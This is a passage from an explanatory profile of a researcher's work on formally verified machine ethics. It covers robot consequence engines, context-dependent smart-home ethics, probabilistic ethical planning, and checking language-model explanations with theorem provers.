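Suppose one action would drop the robot into the hole and leave the person untouched, while another would make the robot collide with the person. The engine keeps only the first, because it compares the person's outcomes, scored 0 and 4, before the robot's. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this is too rigid, since one might accept a minor inconvenience to a person to save the robot from destruction.

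They checked the engine in two ways. The first used a simulated world, a five-by-five grid containing a robot, two people and a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. It did prove that if the robot believes a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in.

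The researchers then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. It found that one person never falls into the hole and the other falls in with probability 0.71875. These figures are not very informative about real robots, because the robot's first move in the simulation always took it to the far corner of the grid, which put the hole between it and the second person.

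The second check covered only the engine. The researchers gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes: the person falls in the hole, the robot falls in, the person collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 possible sets of outcomes for each action and 65,536 for all four together. The researchers used AJPF to prove that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will lead to a person falling in, every other action would lead to that too. If it selects one that drops the robot in the hole, every alternative would either do the same or lead to a person falling in or colliding.

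This second result is more useful because it doesn't depend on the grid or on where the hole is. But it takes the simulator's predictions as given, so an engine with a poor simulator could pass the check and still let someone fall. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it could lead the robot into a position where every further choice is bad.

### Stepping in before harm occurs

Winfield's original robot could evaluate every possible move because its surroundings were simple enough to divide into a small grid. In most real settings, there would be too many moves to simulate. An ethical component that judges only the moves already on the robot's list of options might never evaluate a rescue.

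Paul Bremner, a robotics researcher at the University of the West of England, worked with Dennis and colleagues to add a planner in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). If every candidate task would leave a person heading for danger, the planner suggests three points on the person's predicted path where the robot could intercept them. The simulator tests these too, and a decision module picks the best.

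The team used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a code of ethics for testing. In order of priority, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are familiar and simple, but said the laws are not a workable code. For instance, the laws don't determine whom to save if two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one.

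The decision module is a BDI agent written in Python that compares tasks law by law. The team avoided a single numerical score, partly because people find it hard to see why one number is higher than another, and partly because arbitrary numbers can give a model checker endless cases to explore. They verified only the decision module, giving it two or three candidate tasks. For each law and each pair of tasks, AJPF tried all three possibilities, with the first task better, the second better, or the two equal. It proved, for example, that if the module chooses a task that violates the third law, every other available task violates the first or second.

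They also ran the system on real robots, with one robot playing the human. Bremner and colleagues describe it as the first robot controller of this kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. Its "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, logs the situations the robot meets and its decisions so people can examine them afterwards.

### Rules that change with the circumstances

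In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues give the example of a smart home that could save electricity by switching off lights. Having the lights off adds 1 point, while being unable to see subtracts 10 points in the evening and nothing at night. Switching off the lights therefore scores −9 in the evening and 1 at night, so the home should do it only at night.

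Their system, Juno, has sets of changes to its ethical settings, each with a condition such as "it is night". Before each decision, it works out which conditions hold, updates the settings and passes them to HERA, an existing ethical reasoner that can apply different moral theories. Dennis and colleagues tried two. The utilitarian version picks the action with the best total score. The Kantian version rules out actions that use anyone merely as a means to an end, then chooses among the rest in the same way as the utilitarian version.

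The two versions differ in when they switch on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. The utilitarian home switches it on if a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. The Kantian home switches it on only if the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from those.

People may want to change such settings as their views change, for example about screen time. They can test a change to the rules for a games console by trying it out, but it isn't safe to test the response to a fire that way. AJPF explored every combination and sequence of circumstances and proved that both versions of the home will attempt an evacuation if they believe there is a fire. If a user's change broke this property, AJPF would return a counterexample showing when the home would fail to attempt an evacuation.

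### Who decides what is ethical?

Proofs of this kind are rare in machine ethics. Dyoub and Lisi (2025) report in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* that most work on implementing machine ethics is evaluated only informally or not at all. They include the 2015 consequence engine among the exceptions.

But a proof that a machine follows its stated ethics doesn't show that those ethics are right. If the unmanned aircraft's designers had ranked property above people, AJPF could equally have proved that the aircraft respects that ranking. In the 2021 paper, Dennis and her co-authors similarly warn that the same techniques could produce deliberately unethical behaviour. They also ask whom developers consult about a system's values, and whom they leave out.

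Dennis has not claimed to answer the underlying moral questions. She and Fisher begin *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) by saying that there is no consensus on the nature of morality, which values matter most or how to decide between competing rules. They argue that ethical reasoning would be hard to implement even if philosophers settled all of this.

Dennis told Pauli in November 2020 that people must be able to see what ethics a system contains and, at some level, sign it off. Depending on the system, a government, a user group or a person at home might do this. She thinks the decision is partly political, because someone has to judge whether high standards of assurance are worth their cost. In practice, nobody wants to fill in a 40-page questionnaire before getting into a car, and she fears that ethical settings could become like internet cookie notices.

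Driverless cars illustrate why Dennis wants the decision made openly. A human driver about to hit one of two people has no time to deliberate, but a programmer can decide in advance how the car should choose. She asks whether the car should have information for comparing the two people, such as their criminal records. She thinks most people would say no to criminal records, but many would want the car to give children priority over adults, and it isn't obvious where to draw the line.

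Transparency matters to this view because people can only sign off on what they can inspect. Dennis belongs to an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also publishes technical standards. Winfield is the first of 13 authors, and Dennis the third, on a 2021 paper presenting IEEE P7001, a proposed standard on transparency.

She also told Pauli that a verified physical system can still go wrong, because any proof relies on simplifications. Bremner and colleagues likewise claim only to show that an agent's "actions are taken for the right reasons". For their robot, these are reasons that fit the code of ethics its designers gave it.

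### Why sign-off isn't enough

Dennis complicates her own view in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, where she and Fisher argue that stakeholders' approval of a machine's values does not make the machine correct by construction, so it still needs further verification. They illustrate this with a mistake from their own work on the smart home.

They had also tried a third moral theory, the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. It permits some actions with both good and bad consequences, as long as the good outweighs the bad, nobody intends the bad, and the bad is not the means to the good. In a simplified version of their model, there is a fire and it is dark. Having the lights on scores −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe scores 10.

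The home should turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. But people need the lights on to see their way out. A consequence with a negative score is therefore the means to one with a positive score, which the principle forbids. So the home does not evacuate them, even though the benefit is ten times the harm.

Every line of the model looked reasonable, and the researchers had not foreseen the result. A homeowner asked to approve the same settings would probably have missed it too. The team could not agree on a fix in time for the 2021 paper, which reports the successful proofs for the other two theories and leaves this case out. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of having the lights on, so that the bad consequence would no longer be a means to the good one.

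Dennis and Fisher conclude that developers should check two kinds of property. The first is whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly, as in the proofs about Asimov's laws. The second is whether the chosen rules give the right answer in particular situations, such as always evacuating in a fire or preferring an empty field to a road. Checking the second kind partly answers the objection, because it tests the stated ethics against judgements that people hold more firmly than any theory. It can't help with dilemmas where people disagree about the answer, and someone still has to choose the situations. Dennis and Fisher present the two categories as a first step and ask other researchers to develop a more systematic list.

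### From choosing actions to training models

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) apply the 2016 result to systems that learn. They cite it as showing that formal verification can establish that an agent selects the most ethical plan available under a given policy. They want to use explicit ethical properties both to choose between actions and throughout the development of an AI system, for instance to generate training examples.

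Their demonstration program ranks actions much as the 2013 agent did. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100) and lying breaches truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks lying above telling the truth. It also allows for strict rules that lower-priority benefits can't override, and it reports ties so that a person can step in. The program only compares actions that someone has already described to it. Drechsler and Plump outline how its results could be used in training, but they have not trained a model this way.

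Like Dennis, Drechsler and Plump accept that any guarantee is relative to the chosen ethics and the model of the world. That model is especially hard to get right for a system that deals in ordinary language. Their program can rank a manipulative message below an honest one, but something else has to recognise that the message is manipulative. They consider it unrealistic to verify the inner workings of a large language model with current techniques, and suggest checking parts of the system that are easier to verify, such as its use of tools and memory.

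## What has she done at Manchester since 2020, and what is her role now?

Dennis became a lecturer at Liverpool in 2019 and moved to the University of Manchester in 2020. Dixon, a computer scientist who works on theorem proving and on verifying robots, was a professor at Liverpool until June 2020 and is now also at Manchester. Fisher holds a Royal Academy of Engineering chair there. As people left Liverpool, their lab there became the Autonomy and Verification Network so that they could keep working together. Fisher leads the network, which has members at Manchester, Nottingham, Aberdeen, and Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy.

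### Robots in hazardous places

Some of the Manchester work began at Liverpool. Dennis's CV lists her as a co-investigator, one of the academics who share responsibility for a grant, on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear (RAIN) and the Future AI and Robotics Hub for Space (FAIR-SPACE), two research hubs funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The group also worked with a third hub, ORCA, on offshore robots.

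A robot can spare people from entering a radioactive building, but the site's operator first needs a safety case, a documented argument that the robot is safe enough for the job. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) presents a first attempt at one for an autonomous robot on a British nuclear site. It found that existing ways of analysing hazards still work for autonomous robots, but that evidence is missing when the safety argument relies on the robot's own decisions. The paper describes one approach that operators could use now, which gives up some of the benefits of autonomy, and outlines another that might recover them. Proofs about an agent's decisions, such as those AJPF produces, are one possible source of the missing evidence.

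People who work with such a robot may also want to know why it did something. A BDI agent can report the beliefs and goals behind an action, but people may not find that kind of explanation useful. Hazel Taylor, Dennis and three Manchester colleagues used interviews to study this, and presented the work at a conference on human-robot interaction in *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (Taylor, Jay and colleagues, 2022).

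The group's largest current project is the Centre for Robotic Autonomy in Demanding and Long-lasting Environments (CRADLE), which runs from September 2023 to August 2028. Fisher leads the academic side, and the University of Manchester lists Dennis as one of 17 co-investigators. The original industrial partner was the engineering company Jacobs, and the planned uses included nuclear decommissioning, space, and the inspection and repair of roads, bridges and water networks (Marsh, 2023, *The University of Manchester launches new robotics research centre*). Nuclear Engineering International's *UK funding for international robotics research centre* gives a budget of $11 million over five years, with $4.6 million from Jacobs and the rest from the university and EPSRC. The industrial partner is now Amentum, another engineering company, according to its *Robotics Design and Development for Harsh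 Environments*.

### Who is responsible?

Two other projects were part of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, a national research programme. The group took part in the programme's Verifiability Node, which the Autonomy and Verification Network describes as a focal point for British research on verifying autonomous systems. It focused particularly on high-level decisions involving ethics and regulations, and combined formal verification with checks while a system runs.

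The other project, Computational Agent Responsibility, ran from January 2022 to June 2024 with EPSRC funding. Fisher led it, with Dennis and the philosophers Helen Beebee and Ann Whittle as co-investigators. The University of Manchester's *Computational Agent Responsibility* explains that simple labels such as "right" and "wrong" don't capture enough of what matters in high-level decisions. The researchers wanted an account of responsibility that philosophers could defend, programmers could implement and a verification tool could check. They organised a workshop, *Formalising Responsibility*, on questions such as who is responsible for what an autonomous decision-maker produces and how responsibility works when several agents share a task.

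### Choosing when the outcome is uncertain

The responsibility project also helped to fund work on a weakness in Dennis's earlier ethical agents. The unmanned aircraft of 2013 treated a remote chance of hitting someone the same as a near certainty. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues designed a procedure that takes probabilities into account.

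They took the idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. To judge an action, one looks back from each of its possible outcomes and asks whether the decision is still defensible, given what one knew when making it. Suppose someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss and lose, they end up with nothing, but they can defend having taken an even chance of something far better than an apple. Taking the apple would mean passing up that chance without a good reason, so they should toss the coin.

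Kolker and colleagues turned this into a procedure that a program can follow. Each possible outcome starts with an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. An outcome of another action defeats that argument if, according to some moral theory, both of these hold:

1. The other outcome is better.
2. The other action was also the better bet when the agent had to choose.

The second condition protects a reasonable gamble that turns out badly. The program adds up the probabilities of each action's undefeated outcomes and chooses the action with the highest total.

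Their test case is an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system detects that everyone else on the course has borrowed the same book. Recommending it would help the student but would use the others' borrowing records without their consent. If the system recommends the book, the student has a 60 percent chance of using it. The student has a 70 percent chance of passing with the book and a 30 percent chance without it. There is also a 5 percent chance that the others find out.

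The student's overall chance of passing after a recommendation is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, compared with 0.30 if the system ignores the book. The researchers first tried the procedure with a utilitarian theory alone, using three sets of scores:

| Scores | Average score if it recommends the book | Average score if it ignores the book | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
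| Passing +1, others finding out −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, others finding out −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |

In each row, the procedure picks the action with the higher average score, as a standard expected-utility calculation would. This always happens with a single theory and a single scale, because only the action with the better average can meet the second condition.

The procedure contributes more when moral theories disagree. Kolker and colleagues reused the scores in the first row and added a strict rule against misusing personal data. Recommending the book breaks this rule in every outcome, while ignoring the book never does, so all the arguments for recommending it are defeated. The utilitarian theory still defeats the argument for ignoring the book in the case where the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The probabilities of the undefeated arguments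 therefore total 0 for recommending the book and 0.3 for ignoring it, so the system ignores it.

The researchers acknowledge that combining incompatible theories could produce a "worst of both worlds" answer. Another difficulty is that, to avoid deciding exactly how many apples a holiday is worth, they let a programmer put the holiday in a higher class that no number of apples can match. Even a tiny chance of the holiday then outweighs a lifetime's supply of apples. This partly brings back the problem with the 2013 aircraft, because a remote possibility can again determine the choice.

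### From single choices to plans

The 2023 program judged one action at a time, and someone had to list the possible outcomes. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to plans that set out what to do in each situation as events unfold. Dennis was again a co-author, and CRADLE helped fund the work.

They use a dilemma from the ethics literature. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. In the simplest version, a new supply will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 60 percent chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin immediately, the possible outcomes are:

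| Outcome | Probability | Score at −10 per death |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Both die | 0.10 | −20 |

Stealing has an average score of −5, compared with −8.4 for waiting both hours, so a utilitarian theory favours stealing. An absolute rule against theft favours waiting. The people who approve the system can rank one theory above another, and the higher one then overrides objections from the lower. If they rank the theories equally, the program compares arguments as before.

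The researchers' experiment used a longer version with ten-minute steps, a chance that Hal is caught, and the option of leaving money for Carla. The program first discards any plan if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It then gives each remaining plan a "non-acceptability" score, which counts the objections to each outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. The best plan has the lowest score, and a score above zero indicates a moral dilemma.

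| Priorities | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Both lives equal | Steals | 0.109 |
| Carla's life first | Waits | 0 |
| Hal's life first | Steals | 0 |
| Both lives and a rule against theft, all equal | Steals | 0.237 |
| Hal's life and a rule allowing theft with compensation, both above Carla's life | Steals and leaves the larger sum | 0.147 |

The rule against theft is supposed to be absolute, but Hal steals when it ranks equally with the two lives. The rule has to rank higher to be binding. Compensation appears to make the theft easier to defend, since the score falls from 0.237 to 0.147. However, the last run also ranked Carla's life below Hal's, so compensation may not explain the whole difference.

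An ethical planner also has to get its ordinary work done. Kolker and colleagues give the example of a system that manages a company's investments and keeps donating to charity until the company is bankrupt. Their program prevents this by discarding any plan whose expected cost exceeds a budget. It then looks for the most ethical remaining plan, using cost to break ties.

Each run of the insulin problem took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem was small, with 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of ways a plan can unfold may grow exponentially with the plan's length, so the researchers recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They tested both programs on examples but did not use AJPF to prove properties of either program.

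### Checking explanations from language models

Dennis has also returned to theorem proving, this time to check explanations written by large language models. These can sound convincing without supporting their conclusions. For example, "the robot stopped because there was an obstacle" leaves out the premise that the robot stops for obstacles. A reader will probably fill in that premise without noticing, but a theorem prover can't complete the proof until someone states it.

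*Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with a theorem prover to check and improve explanations. Dennis is one of its four authors. The same team had earlier worked on refining language models' ethical explanations, and they followed the 2024 paper with *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025). NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another.

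Like the proof critics in Dennis's doctorate, this approach uses the prover's results to decide what to repair. But a theorem prover checks only the logical version of an explanation, not whether the premises are true or whether the translation into logic kept the meaning of the original English.

Dennis says on her homepage that she is looking for PhD students interested in formal methods, verification, agent programming, and logic-based approaches to ethics and explanation. She adds that her background is not in neural networks, deep learning, language models or robotic control theory, and that she isn't qualified to supervise students who want to specialise in them.

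### What she and her colleagues think is still unsolved

Dennis and Fisher wrote *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) with seven others. The paper sets out an agenda for the field and gives the consensus view of an IEEE working group with members from universities, industry and government. It traces the main difficulties to uncertainty and context.

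Uncertainty is a problem because engineers usually verify a system against a model of its surroundings, and they can't model what they haven't thought of. Context includes the legal, ethical and social expectations that apply to a decision. Designers used to deal with these before a system went into use. When the system makes its own decisions, someone has to turn each expectation into a behavioural requirement that a tool can check.

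That translation is hard even for a simple safety target. Suppose a car must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major roads. Collecting enough data to test this would mean putting unverified cars on the road for a long time. Engineers instead work out how reliable the sensors, controls and other parts need to be for the car to meet the target. Leahy and colleagues say that this approach must change to cover systems that interpret what they sense and make their own plans, and that researchers need ways to check that a system whose parts meet their requirements will also meet the overall target.

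Another problem, which the 2018 cruise-control work also left open, is what to do when something goes wrong. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes are getting weaker. A monitor can detect the change, but it can't decide whether the car should brake earlier, stop or keep to less dangerous conditions. They suggest that a system might eventually reassess its own verification after such a change, for example by running more simulations, but they add that it would then be a challenge to verify the part of the system that does this.

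They also say that verifying the behaviour of systems containing opaque AI is an unsolved problem, because the AI components can be huge and may keep changing, and because assumptions about the data they will receive are very likely to be wrong. Dennis, Dixon and Fisher discussed related problems at a workshop in the Netherlands in June 2024. The workshop's report, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), describes a trade-off between systems that reason with explicit symbols, such as BDI agents, which are often easier to understand and verify, and machine learning, which usually handles large problems better. Attempts to combine the two have unresolved reliability problems.

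### Her current posts

Dennis is now a Reader at Manchester, a rank just below professor in the traditional British system. Her older CV page still lists her previous title, Senior Lecturer. The University of Manchester's *Autonomy and verification* page lists her as "Area Lead" of the Autonomy and Verification Group, whose members include Dixon, Fisher, Emily Collins, Marie Farrell and Mehran Hosseini.

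She is also vice-chair of SIGAI, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, for a term from July 2025 to June 2028. She had been the group's conference coordinator since 2019. ACM (2025) listed her and Jiaoyang Li as the candidates for vice-chair, and Tulane University's *Tulane's Nicholas Mattei Elected Chair of ACM SIGAI* reported that Dennis won.

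In 2026 Dennis and Chris Amato chaired the programme of AAMAS, the main international conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, held in Cyprus in May. According to IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026), the programme committee reviewed 1,359 papers for the main track and accepted 338 as full papers, about a quarter. Another 193 appeared as extended abstracts.

The conference added a subject area for generative and agentic AI, which covers agents built on large language models. The new area received 191 submissions, making it the third largest of the 11, behind learning and game theory. The area for engineering and analysing multi-agent systems received 110, and the one that includes norms and ethics received 53.
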